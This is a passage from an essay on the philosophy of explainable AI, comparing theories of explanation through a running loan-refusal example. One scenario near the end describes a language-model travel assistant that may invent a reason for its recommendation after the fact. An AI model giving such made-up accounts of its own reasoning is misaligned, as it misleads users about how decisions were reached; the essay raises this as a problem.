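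Perhaps they mean that she must know how to use the facts as an answer to her question. That excludes the complaints office, but it relies on people to recognise an answer to "why?". Capone and Bertolaso may be content with that, since they hold that the practice of explaining can't be reduced to anything simpler. Even without a definition, we could see that a letter containing only the word "Income" explains nothing. But explanations would then be descriptions that play a particular part in a conversation, and the phrase "nothing more than descriptions" would have to be dropped.

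Alternatively, they could specify what the user has to be able to do. For a refused applicant, this might be to check the lender's arithmetic, challenge the refusal or get approved next time. The inspector could then test whether a group of applicants can do this with the letter. But then "users know what to do with them" has become a criterion for explanations of loan refusals, which is most of a definition for that purpose.

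This second option is compatible with the rest of their paper. They expect that researchers who accept their premises will be able to write explanation procedures and "justification criteria" for particular sectors. Lending and medicine, for example, could have different criteria. They also imagine experts in each field who could provide post-hoc justifications when necessary. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who defend definitions, ask only that each one fit its purpose. In practice, both sides could give the inspector the same checklist but would disagree about whether to call it a definition.

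The comparison with conversation also has a practical limit. When two people talk, a vague word does little harm because the listener can ask again. If the applicant says she doesn't follow the formula, the officer can try a counterfactual. But if the lender sends the same kind of letter to ten thousand people, nobody notices when one of them doesn't understand it. The inspector also has to judge the letters without hearing the applicants' questions.

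Ribera and Lapedriza's interactive explanations, or Capone and Bertolaso's experts, would restore some of the conversation. Without something similar, the fact that "explanation" works well enough between people is little reason to expect it to work in automated letters.

### Whether there can be a theory of explanation

Capone and Bertolaso cite Emmert-Streib and colleagues for the claim that a theory of explanation is unthinkable, but that paper is about theories in fields such as physics and medicine, not theories of explanation. Emmert-Streib and colleagues say that the best theories in physics answer every question within their scope, but the answers are mathematical and people have to interpret them in ordinary language. Physicists still don't agree on how to interpret quantum mechanics. If someone found an equally good theory of cancer, only specially trained mathematicians could understand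 it, and most doctors would find it opaque. No such theory is in sight for fields such as economics and sociology.

These are reasons to expect less from explainable AI, but not to think that a theory of *explaining* is impossible. Such a theory would describe what makes something an explanation of a tumour, a refused loan or anything else. We could have it without a theory of cancer, which would describe how tumours develop, or vice versa.

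Part of the difficulty is that one can tie explanation to theory in at least three ways:

- An explanation has to cite a theory or a law.
- The word "explanation" gets its meaning from a theory, as "electron" does.
- There is a general theory of explaining, which says what makes something an explanation.

Capone and Bertolaso's examples count against the claim that an explanation has to cite a theory. A few facts about past purchases can explain a recommendation without any theory or law. Hempel would have disagreed, and Emmert-Streib and colleagues seem to as well. They say that even the most powerful AI models of complex systems would be far from a theory "and for this reason lack explanatory capabilities".

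Capone and Bertolaso's strongest point, about ordinary language, counts against the claim that the word "explanation" gets its meaning from a theory. Children learn to ask for and give explanations without any philosophy of science, and a researcher who wants to know what the public expects from an explanation has to start from that everyday use.

But neither point rules out a general theory of explaining. "Memory" is an ordinary word, and psychologists still have theories of memory. Lewis gives a general account on which someone explains an event by giving information about its causal history, without having to cite a theory. Explanations of chess rules and jokes are hard to fit into this account, and it may be wrong, but we would have to examine the account to show that, because the fact that "explanation" is an ordinary word isn't enough.

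Capone and Bertolaso don't make clear how much they mean to deny, because they reject a theory of explanation only "in the same way as we have a theory for physics". If they mean a set of axioms that yields testable predictions, few people would disagree, and someone who wants to define explanation doesn't need such axioms. If they mean that nothing general is true of explanations, they need a stronger argument, especially since they also make general claims about explanations.

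Their main evidence is that what suffices as an explanation depends on the problem, the level of abstraction and the audience. But a theory can cover things that vary. The time of high tide varies by harbour and by day, and the theory of tides accounts for this variation. A theory of explanation could likewise account for how a good answer depends on the question and the person asking. The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein set out to provide such a theory.

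## Theories that define explanation by its place in a conversation

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can ask different why-questions, so he identifies a question by three things:

- The topic is the fact that the person asks about, for example that the lender refused the applicant.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives, made up of the topic and the things that might have been true instead.
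- The relevance relation is the way in which an answer has to bear on the topic and its rivals.

One of his examples shows why he needs the relevance relation. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" can both be good answers, depending on whether the person wants a mechanism or a function. The topic and its rivals are the same in both cases.

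An answer has the form "this topic, in contrast to its rivals, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that the topic is true, that its rivals are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the required way. The person asking also assumes some of this. If the lender had refused the neighbour too, the applicant's question about the difference between them would have no answer, and the officer should correct it.

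"Why did you refuse me?" states only the topic, so the applicant and the officer have to get the rest from the context. These are some of the questions she might have in mind:

| Question | What counts as relevant | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour? | Points lost on each input, compared with him | The missed payment (3 points) |
| Why did you refuse me and not an average applicant? | Points lost on each input, compared with the average | Mainly time in the job (3), then income (2), then missed payments (1.5) |
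| Why did you refuse me and not an average applicant? | Any input that would have brought approval at its average value | Any one of the three |
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | The purpose of the rule | Presumably, to avoid bad loans |

The two questions about the average applicant have the same topic and contrast class but different answers. One answer is that her time in the job lowered her score the most. The other is that any one of three changes would have got her the loan, since she would have scored 7 with an average time in the job, 6 with an average income, and 5.5 with the average of half a missed payment.

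Van Fraassen also grades answers. An answer is better if it is more likely to be true given what people already know, favours the topic more strongly over its rivals, and compares well with other available answers. "You applied on a Tuesday" may be true, but it is a poor answer if the lender approves Tuesday's applicants as often as anyone else.

This theory is general but still allows the right answer to vary, which Capone and Bertolaso seem to think impossible. It uses the same structure for every why-question, and the context supplies the details.

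Van Fraassen also uses context to address the flagpole problem. He tells a story about a man who chooses the height of a tower so that its shadow will reach a certain terrace. In that context, he argues, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. A critic can reply that the builder's wish for such a shadow explains the height, and that this wish came before the tower, as a cause should.

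### Whether anything can explain anything

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), object that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on the relevance relation. In one of their examples, the relation is "astral influence", and the positions of the stars and planets count as explaining why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did.

We can do the same for the loan by defining a relevance relation that holds only between the fact that the branch has a green door and the refusal. "We refused you because the branch has a green door" then meets all the conditions for an answer.

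Van Fraassen could reply that the green door is a terrible answer, since it doesn't make a refusal any more likely than an approval. But that depends on which background knowledge we use. The applicant already knows that the lender refused her, so we have to set that knowledge aside before asking whether the door makes the refusal more likely. Van Fraassen gives no general rule for what else to set aside. Suppose we keep the true statement "either the door isn't green or the lender refused her". Together with the fact that the door is green, it guarantees the refusal.

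A better reply is to limit the relevance relation to real dependence. For questions about how the lender's software reached a decision, only the software's inputs and what it does with them would count as relevant. This limit is easier to set for an algorithm than for most of nature, because the program determines what its output depends on. Questions about the purpose of the three-point penalty would need a different limit, perhaps to the reasons people actually had for setting the penalty.

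The theory then also needs an account of dependence, such as Woodward's, so the structure of questions is no longer enough to define explanation. This seems a minor limitation, because the refusal depends on many things and the conversation can still determine which of them the officer should mention.

### Explaining as an act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Achinstein defines an explanation as the product of an act of explaining. Speakers perform this act when they say something with the intention of making a subject understandable, by getting the listener to know that what they say is a correct answer to a question.

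Philosophers call acts that we perform in saying something, such as promising or warning, illocutionary acts, and Achinstein counts explaining among them. A loan officer who tells an applicant "You missed a payment" is explaining if he says it to make the refusal understandable, but he may only be reproaching her if he says it to shame her. Achinstein's theory isn't limited to answers to "why" questions, so it also covers explaining the rules of chess. A speaker can also explain something incorrectly, because explaining requires only the intention to make it understandable.

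*Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) describes two further parts of the theory that could be useful to a lender. A speaker may leave out whatever the listener can fill in. A context can also include "instructions", which are rules, perhaps from mathematics or the law, that answers must follow. A regulator could use such rules to exclude the one-word letter "Income".

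This theory is hard to use in software mainly because it requires an intention, and a program that fills in refusal letters presumably doesn't intend anything. Sovrano and Vitali therefore replace the intention with answering questions that the user probably has but hasn't asked, which a program can do. They compare this to a professor who begins a course with an overview. The students don't yet know enough to ask anything, so the professor anticipates basic questions such as what the subject is, what it is for and how it works.

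Their software extracts facts from ordinary documents and organises them around such questions. They tested it with more than 60 participants on two systems, a neural network that decided credit applications and a model that predicted heart disease. They compared three ways of explaining each system:

- a static page that gave users all the information at once
- an interactive version that answered only "how" and "why" questions, which users couldn't word themselves
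- an interactive version that answered more kinds of question and also let users type their own

Sovrano and Vitali report a statistically significant improvement in effectiveness as the software answered more questions, and satisfaction also tended to rise. They take this as evidence for their understanding of illocution.

The test is better evidence for the software than for the theory. The most capable version anticipated more questions than the "how" and "why" version and also let users ask their own, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these changes. More importantly, someone who thinks an explanation is a deduction from laws would also expect people to do better when they can find the information they need.

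*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) uses the same idea to score texts. Language models estimate how well a text answers basic questions about each important aspect of its subject, and the average of these estimates is the text's degree of explainability. Two user studies with more than 190 participants, again on a healthcare system and a finance system, produced statistically significant results in line with the scores.

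They keep this score separate from truth because a false explanation can still be high-quality. A letter could therefore score well by using the two-year rule to answer every "why", "how" and "what if" about the refusal. An inspector could use the score to find letters that say too little, but she would have to check separately whether they were correct.

### Finding causes and conveying them

The psychologist Denis Hilton makes a similar separation in *Conversational Processes and Causal Explanation* (1990). He points out that explaining involves a speaker, a listener and the thing being explained. The speaker first has to find out what caused the event, then choose which causes to mention to fill the gap in the listener's knowledge.

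Hilton uses Grice's maxims to describe how people make this choice, and Ribera and Lapedriza also recommend them for AI systems. When the applicant asks about her neighbour, the officer can say "you had a missed payment". Reciting the formula would give her more than she needs, while "your score was too low" would give her too little. Mentioning her income would be irrelevant, because her neighbour earns the same.

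The maxims sometimes conflict with other expectations. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) imagines a doctor who recommends surgery on a hunch. When the patient asks why, an honest answer would be "I just have a strong feeling", but this may seem inappropriate for a doctor, so the doctor cites studies instead.

Miller brought this research into explainable AI. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and drew four main conclusions:

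- People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- They expect one or two causes, selected from a possibly endless number, and cognitive biases influence the selection.
- Causes usually satisfy them better than probabilities do. A statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless something explains the generalisation itself.
- Explaining is social, so what a speaker says depends on what they think the listener believes.

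Miller argues that attributing causes is not enough to explain a decision. After SHAP produces its three numbers, someone still has to decide what the applicant is asking and which of the numbers, if any, would help her. Miller thinks the experts who build models are badly placed to judge this for lay people, and he complains that XAI researchers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

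His evidence comes mainly from people explaining things to other people. To connect it to AI, he cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from them as from people. The argument is plausible for a chatbot, but less obviously so for a printed letter from a bank.

People don't always select causes the way they should. A lender that doesn't want the applicant to come back could tell her about the missed payment, which she can't undo, and leave out that another year in her job would be enough. Its answer would be true, and would even be the right answer to the question about her neighbour. Even an officer who finds all the causes can mislead her by choosing badly among them.

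### What the listener can do with an answer

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) argues that realist theories of explanation don't suit automated decisions. A realist theory, in the paper's sense, treats explanation as a relation between things in the world that holds no matter who is asking. The paper's example is the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory, in which nothing explains itself, no two things explain each other, and if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z.

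Two counterexamples challenge Nozick's three rules for explanation. In a long enough chain where each thing explains the next, the first may not explain the last. In mathematics, the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent, and either can arguably explain the other, depending on which one a person learned first. Other realists don't have to accept all three rules, so the examples don't necessarily count against them.

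Besold and Uckelman's more general argument starts from the question "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that it reflects certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, and that the dealer had no other colours. Each gives a reason, but which one explains the colour depends on whether the person asking is in a physics lesson, a paint shop or a conversation about a friend's surprising new car. A realist can agree and say that the colour really depends on all these things, and that context only determines which is worth mentioning. Besold and Uckelman partly allow this. They say that such a dependence can be enough for an explanation, but isn't always enough and isn't necessary.

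Under one theory, a reason counts as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" therefore isn't normally an explanation, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there is no more candy.

They are less clear about what happens when a reason fails the last condition. They conclude that the story that thunder is Thor banging his hammer isn't a very good explanation because it is so far from the truth. But if approximate truth is necessary, the story isn't an explanation at all. They also don't say how much truth is required, so their conditions don't settle whether the two-year rule explains the refusal.

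They also claim that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what another person knows and wants to know is private. If that were true, it would be very difficult to inspect refusal letters. The claim also seems exaggerated, since teachers regularly find out whether an explanation has worked by setting an exercise.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) first connect understanding to inference. For example, someone who has memorised a textbook on computers but can't work out that a particular computer stopped because its disk broke doesn't understand computers. They then define something's explainability, roughly, as the extent to which a given explainer can convey information that enables a given audience to draw the inferences about it that they need for the purposes at hand.

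The purposes that count are those of the people discussing whether something is explainable, who may not be the audience for the explanation. Suppose a regulator wants loan applicants to be able to challenge mistakes. If a letter satisfies an applicant but doesn't enable her to notice that the lender entered the wrong income, it fails by the regulator's standard, even if she never wanted to check. Nyrup and Robinson think that defining explainability by these purposes helps reveal disagreements about what people *ought* to be able to do with an explanation.

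They apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. The model was 88 per cent accurate on patients outside its training data, some of them from another hospital. It is a weighted sum of just nine inputs, taken from brain scans and clinical details such as the patient's age, and its developers describe it as having good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson ask who needs to understand it, and for what:

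- Researchers who want to compare the model with other studies can do so easily, because it is simple and its inputs correspond to brain areas that neuroscientists already study. For them it is highly explainable.
- Doctors deciding whether to use it at a new hospital, with different patients, need to know whether its correlations will hold there. Depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and experience of meditation can all affect activity in one of the brain networks it relies on, and nobody knows enough about their influence. For this purpose it is not fully explainable.
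- Doctors treating a patient need to combine the prediction with other evidence, such as a blood test. If the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme in the blood, then a positive test adds little to a positive prediction. They often won't know whether it does, so for them, too, the model is not fully explainable.

The case shows that a readable formula isn't enough for every purpose. It also shows how broadly the definition uses the word "explainable". The doctors at the new hospital know how the model calculates its predictions but lack knowledge about brains, so a discovery in neuroscience could make the model more explainable to them without anyone changing it or learning more about how it works. Nyrup and Robinson accept that the missing information needn't count as an explanation *of* the system. Someone who wants to know how a decision came about should therefore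 specify that as the purpose.

Nyrup and Robinson also respond to a version of Kitcher and Salmon's objection. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that information about the stars can be a good explanation if its only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. But they say this is rarely the only purpose, and that offering a family only a coherent story would arguably be paternalistic and manipulative. They think the real disagreement would then be about ethics.

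Nyrup and Robinson say that a good explanation enables people to draw inferences "competently". They could have required competent inferences to be reliable, in which case information about the stars wouldn't help the relatives draw competent inferences about the patient. They prefer to leave room for the view that, for someone who is dying, a meaningful story may matter more than an accurate one.

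### Explanation as dialogue

If an explanation depends on the question, it would help to let people ask follow-up questions. Berman wanted to design software that could explain an algorithm's outputs in conversation, so he studied how people explain them to one another. In his experiment, 74 participants each rated ten short pieces of music, and simple statistical models estimated their personalities from the ratings. He then paired the participants in an online chat. One person could see the other's results, along with charts of how the models had reached them, and had to explain them. The other had to find out the results and what they were based on.

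Only nine of the 35 conversations dealt with the basis of the predictions. In those nine, people rarely described the calculation. Most gave a piece of evidence without the rule that connected it to the conclusion. For example, one participant learned that their low openness score was due to not liking loud, high-energy music, and replied "ok, I see" without hearing that the model associates such music with openness.

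Some of the exchanges fit van Fraassen's theory closely. One participant asked "Why am i neurotisk" and the other answered "no, minus 1,2", correcting the question because its topic was false. But a few explainers made things up. One attributed a low neuroticism score to the other person's lack of enthusiasm for death metal, which the models didn't use. The remark was relevant and came at a natural point in the conversation, but it was wrong about how the model had produced the score.

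Berman also examined 12 dialogues about medical judgements made without AI and found similar habits, including leaving out the connecting rule. This gives some support to Miller's assumption that people will explain algorithms much as they explain other things. The samples are small. The people in the chats were also explaining an algorithm to another person, so the results don't show how people would react to explanations from a machine.

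Listeners fill in what an explanation leaves out, perhaps incorrectly. Berman proposes using models for which the obvious guess is right. If the officer says "you haven't been in your job long", the applicant will naturally assume that more time in the job would have raised her score. That is always true of the lender's formula but, as with bare counterfactuals, it may be false of a network.

Berman tried this in a workshop with four orthopaedic surgeons, using a tool that predicts the results of spinal surgery. The response was generally positive. One surgeon learned from the tool's explanation that it treated the chance of patient satisfaction as falling steadily with age, and asked whether the real relationship was a curve. Berman checked the data and found a slight curve that peaked at around age 35. So a short explanation in ordinary language was enough for an expert to spot a simplification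 in the model. But two of the surgeons struggled to explain to a hypothetical patient how the prediction was based on past cases. A workshop with four people and no comparison group also can't show whether the explanations improve decisions.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, go further and argue that whether an explanation works depends partly on timing, tone and the history of the conversation. Their position paper uses scenarios and reports no experiment. In one scenario, a 72-year-old woman asks her health app what she said that raised a concern. The app replies with her fatigue frequency, average blood pressure and medication score. She finds this confusing and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai say the app failed because it gave her everything at once, without adapting to her or inviting questions. That may be right, but the reply is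 also full of technical terms, and the scenario can't show whether plainer words would have been enough.

### What the conversation settles

The applicant and the officer use the conversation to settle what she is asking and what would be relevant to it. "Your time in the job" is a wrong answer to her question about her neighbour, but it can be the main part of the right answer to her question about the average applicant. They can also agree on how much detail she needs and whether a rough figure will do.

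These theories can't be used to determine whether the answer is correct. If the officer tells her that her neighbour earns more, he has understood her question and given a relevant, clear answer, but the answer is false even if she accepts it. The same is true if he says that the software takes off five points for a missed payment. Someone has to look at the two applications and the formula to find out whether he is right.

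A fluent conversation can even make a wrong answer harder to notice. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a travel assistant tells a user that it recommended parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child. The explanation satisfies him, but he can't tell whether his remark affected the recommendation or whether the assistant, a language model, generated the reason afterwards.

People can also give explanations that hide their real reasons. Berman imagines a caseworker who rejects a man's claim for sickness benefit and tells him that he could do a different kind of job. The real reason is that the caseworker suspects the man of faking his symptoms, because there has been welfare fraud in his neighbourhood. The stated reason is relevant and easy to understand, but the man could ask many follow-up questions without learning the real one.

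## The case for several definitions, or for a different word

An engineer, a rejected applicant and a judge may each want something different when they ask for an explanation. Researchers could accept several definitions, one for each kind of request, or they could stop using the word.

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue for several definitions by way of the history of the bicycle. They rely on a theory from science and technology studies, on which people's interests and choices shape what a technology becomes. The theory has three main terms:

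- Relevant social groups are the people who have a stake in a technology. For the bicycle they include riders, riders' families and mechanics.
- Interpretive flexibility means that these groups can have different ideas of what the technology is. Ehsan and Riedl say that the first bicycles had no brakes because the young men who rode them wanted the thrill.
- Closure happens when some interpretations become stable and others die out. Wheels of equal size, for example, won out over the penny-farthing's huge front wheel and small back one.

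Closure needn't leave only one design, since mountain bikes and electric bikes exist side by side.

In XAI, researchers who work on language often explain an answer with text that justifies it, while those who work on images may use a heatmap. The two groups also test their explanations differently. Ehsan and Riedl think these differences are normal for a young field, and contrast XAI with the bicycle, which has had 200 years to stabilize.

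They also think that settling the meaning too early would do harm. Much of the early work in XAI was for developers and data scientists, and Ehsan and Riedl argue that fixing the meaning of "explainability" then would have left little room for later work for people outside AI. Suppose a regulator had decided in 2016 that an explanation is a list of what each input contributed. The lender could have sent the applicant −2, −1.5 and −3, and researchers would have had little reason to develop the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed a year later.

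The comparison is imperfect because a rider soon finds out whether a bicycle without brakes suits her, while a bad explanation is harder to notice. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. If nobody sets standards, the field could reach closure on whatever people find convincing.

Ehsan and Riedl still ask everyone who writes a paper to say what they mean by "explainability" and to justify how it serves the field's shared goal of making an AI system's workings or decisions easy for people to understand. This is close to the define-first view, applied one paper at a time, and the shared goal already looks like a rough definition. They object to a single definition only "at this stage", so they could accept one later.

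They add, correctly, that AI research got far without an agreed definition of "intelligence". But AI researchers had accepted tests such as ImageNet, and XAI still has none.

### Four kinds of explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, names the kinds of explanation that researchers should keep apart. Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its role for an audience, while Yao asks what someone could change with its help. This follows Woodward's idea that causes are things on which one can intervene. Yao distinguishes four kinds:

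- A Diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output.
- An Expectation explanation describes how the model behaves in general, so that someone can choose or change its design.
- An Explication explanation makes an output understandable to a particular person. What one changes here is the presentation.
- A Role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. Here one might add human review or new regulations.

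No kind of explanation can replace the others. If a patient gets the wrong medicine, the doctor's qualifications show that they were entitled to prescribe, but not whether a faulty test led them to the wrong drug.

Yao puts interpretable models under Expectation, LIME and SHAP's numbers under Diagnostic, and a tool for exploring "what if" questions under Explication. The loan answers would therefore go roughly as follows:

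| Answer | Kind | What someone could change with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Expectation | The software's design, such as a weight or the bar |
| Attribution against the average | Diagnostic | The applicant's result, in principle |
| Counterfactuals | Explication, and arguably Diagnostic | Her grasp of the refusal, and her result |
| Two-year rule | Diagnostic as a local approximation; Expectation if applied to everyone | When she applies again |

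None of the four is a Role explanation. To give one, the lender would have to tell her whether a person reviews refusals, or why it should leave such decisions to software at all. She might well want to know this, and it is useful to have a scheme that shows it is missing.

The scheme helps less in judging the answers she did get. The attribution counts as Diagnostic even though it may mislead her, and the two-year rule, applied to everyone, counts as an Expectation explanation even though it is wrong about the neighbour. So each kind needs its own conditions for success, and Yao leaves the measures of success for later work.

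An inspector who adopts this scheme therefore needs more definitions, because she has to know which kind of explanation the regulator ordered and what counts as a good one of that kind. Some of the narrower definitions are easier to apply. For example, she can check in a minute whether changing an input would have changed the applicant's result. Explication is harder because it requires a standard for understanding, which Yao looks to the social sciences to supply.

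It is also unclear what makes all four kinds *explanations*. Yao says they all qualify because each reveals a relevant point at which someone can intervene. But this is again a single general definition, and it seems too broad, since the address of the lender's complaints office would also count as an explanation. Without this definition, the four kinds might have little in common except the name, which would be a reason to use four different names.

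Yao partly does this by suggesting the name "AI Model Diagnostics" for methods that only reveal a model's mechanisms. Yao compares their role to that of a flight recorder, which is only the start of a plane crash investigation. Investigators may also have to consider the pilots, maintenance crews and regulations, and they recommend ways to prevent another crash. A lender that called its three numbers "diagnostics" rather than an "explanation" would be making the applicant a smaller but more accurate promise.

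### Whether explanation is a red herring

Hodges's Phenomenal World piece also starts from the fact that one event can have many good explanations. Suppose Sally kicks Sam. These explanations can all be correct at once: he insulted her, she was angry, certain regions of her brain became active, her neurons made her muscles contract, and a vast number of particles changed state.

He says the same of neural networks. We can explain an output by the computer's circuits, the code, what each node does or the network's overall structure, so he rejects the idea that nobody can explain these systems. But people who demand explanations haven't said which level they want. They would be most reassured by explanations that cite a person's reasons, but an algorithm has beliefs and desires only as a metaphor.

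Hodges suggests that people may want a clear account of which features an algorithm uses and how. One way to provide this is to compare the algorithm's steps with those a reasonable person would take to make the same decision. This works well for the lender's formula, because a loan officer might also count a missed payment and a short time in the job against an applicant.

He sees a dilemma for more complex systems. If the features and steps closely match those people recognise, the algorithm will look much like a decision tree, and he wrote in 2017 that decision trees perform poorly on most of the tasks in question. If the match is only rough, the imagined reasoning may be an invention. Not everyone puts accuracy first, though. The same newsletter quotes a story about an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its people could relate to the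 rules.

Hodges concludes that explanation is a red herring, but the kick example shows only that a request for an explanation should specify a level, much as the applicant has to specify whether she is asking about her neighbour or the average applicant. And most people would regard a clear account of which features an algorithm uses, and how it uses them, as an explanation.

He could make a better case from the worries he thinks motivate XAI, such as prejudice in the data. An inspector who suspects the software of prejudice against women can test for it without an explanation, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the results. But an applicant who suspects that the lender typed in the wrong income needs to know something about her own case.

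### Understanding as success in use

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that XAI should first ask what it means for someone to understand a model, because otherwise its methods have no well-defined goal. In a later paper, he recommends the label "understandable AI" and says it is largely irrelevant whether we call the ways of reaching understanding "explanations".

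One of his reasons is that the word has come to cover too much. If anything that helps someone understand a model is an explanation, he says, the term no longer has a definite meaning. He would rather keep the word for its traditional meaning in philosophy of science and accept that understanding can come from other things. For example, a mechanical model of the solar system can show someone why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. A subway map gets the distances wrong, but passengers can use it because its lines, stations and intersections are right.

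Páez measures understanding by a person's success in using what they know, so a feeling of understanding is not enough. A student may be able to say that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why the planet is warming. If she understands why, she can also work out what would happen in other circumstances. Being able to repair, improve, profit from or game an AI system is also a sign of understanding it.

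Researchers can test such abilities without agreeing on what an explanation is. Páez describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which 51 graduate business students solved problems about credit scoring. Those who worked from decision tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those who worked from decision trees or lists of rules. Páez considers the result of limited use because the formats were very simple and the participants so alike. In another study, cited in Páez's later paper, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people very little to predict how a network would classify new images.

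This is an advantage over arguing about the word "explanation", but "understanding" doesn't have a clearer definition. Páez admits that philosophers disagree about what it means to "grasp" how things are connected. He also says there is no single benchmark for success. For example, physicists in the seventeenth century found a force intelligible only if bodies touched, but in the eighteenth they accepted gravity acting at a distance.

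Someone therefore has to choose the tasks, and the choice affects which of the lender's answers does best. The two-year rule does well if the task is to get approved next time, but badly if the task is to predict other people's results.

The rule also shows that someone can use a system successfully while misunderstanding it. Suppose the applicant waits a year, gets her loan and concludes that the lender never approves anyone with less than two years in the job. Páez can reply that one success isn't enough. If a tester asked the applicant what would have happened without the missed payment, she would say the lender would still have refused her, when she would have scored 7.

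Asking more questions of this kind doesn't fully remove the difficulty. A clerk with the imaginary list of every possible applicant and decision could look up the correct answer to each one without knowing that the software adds up points. Páez himself says that knowing only which outputs go with which inputs amounts to trusting an oracle. He gives two practical reasons for wanting more. Patterns in past data may not hold in future, and if a decision does harm, past accuracy alone can't show who is to blame.

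His two papers therefore seem to conflict, since the later one favours judging people's understanding by their performance. They are consistent if success is evidence of understanding but not the whole of it. The tester could then add tasks for which the list is no help, such as finding a fault in the software. But she would choose those tasks because she already thinks that understanding requires some grasp of how the parts work together, and "grasp" still lacks an agreed definition.

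### Giving up the promise to explain

In a 2026 position paper, Afroogh and colleagues, nearly fifty in all, call for a move beyond XAI. They object to post-hoc explanations that are supposed to give users the right amount of trust in a black box, but not to readable models or tools that help developers find faults.

Some of their reasons come from experiments. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased model that came with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. The drop alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the harm, because a biased model could mislead people without them.

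Afroogh and colleagues also claim that XAI contradicts itself. By their definitions, a simpler model that explained a black box completely and faithfully would make XAI unnecessary. If the simpler model falls short, they argue, researchers need a third model to explain how it relates to the original, then perhaps a fourth, and so on without end.

Neither half of the argument is convincing. An explanation that makes a black box readable has succeeded, just as a repair succeeds when nothing is left to fix. The paper's own glossary even allows a model to be a black box temporarily. The series of models doesn't have to be endless either. The two-year rule with its qualification leaves out most of the lender's formula, but an inspector can check the rule by running the software on a few cases, without a third model.

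Their more practical complaint is that explanations detailed enough to be accurate are too hard for most users to understand, while simple ones leave out or distort what the model does. This is a problem for large networks, but how much a simple explanation may leave out depends on what the user needs it for.

One proposal is to replace explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. It distinguishes trust, or psychological confidence, from reliance, or practical dependence on a system that performs consistently. People can rely on a system without understanding it. Doctors have used paracetamol safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

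Experts could similarly check the lender's scores against repayment records, though only for the people who got loans, since nobody finds out whether the others would have repaid. A good result would give the lender a reason to rely on the software, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the lender had her income right or what she could do next. Afroogh and colleagues also concede that panels of experts may share the biases of their discipline, slow down the use of new systems, or be influenced by powerful interests.

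They want trained intermediaries to adapt verified results for different groups of users, including people like the applicant, which they describe as "tailoring explanations" to a user's age, cognition and expertise. So a loan officer would still have to decide what to tell her, and could still give any of the same four answers. They also keep LIME and SHAP as tools for developers, under the name "Model-Centered Interpretability".

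The new name could prevent some mistakes by making clear that these tools describe a model, not the world. But "interpretability" is no easier to define. Afroogh and colleagues call a model interpretable if developers and experts in the relevant field can directly understand how it makes decisions, and they offer their working definitions only for use in their own paper. An inspector using this definition would still have to decide what counts as understanding.

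European lawmakers have already used different wording. The phrase at issue in the Austrian phone customer's case doesn't contain the word "explanation", but the judges still had to decide what it required.

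## Whether an explanation of an algorithm must be true

The two-year rule is useful advice for the applicant, but it is false. Whether it explains why she was refused depends partly on whether an explanation has to be true.

Philosophers call this condition factivity. On a factive account, both the explanandum (what is explained) and the explanans (what explains it) must be true. The requirement on the explanandum is fairly uncontroversial, because if the lender had approved the applicant, there would be no refusal to explain. The dispute is about whether the explanans must also be true. Páez insists on one version of this requirement, that the explanatory text be true.

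A true explanation of an algorithm could be one that is accurate about one person, about everyone the explanation covers, or about how the software works. For example, a rule might be right about an applicant but wrong about her neighbour and about the software's calculations.

### Why a surrogate must be wrong somewhere

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, for much the same reason that Afroogh and colleagues give. A completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, so any explanation of a black box must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is among them. Rudin concludes that this person can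 trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. The argument works for explanations of that kind. But an explanation can leave out most of a model without being false, as the qualified two-year rule and the counterfactuals do. Rudin shows that a readable explanation of a black box must be incomplete or wrong. That is still a serious problem in practice, because an analyst who fits a surrogate to a real black box often doesn't know where the surrogate is wrong.

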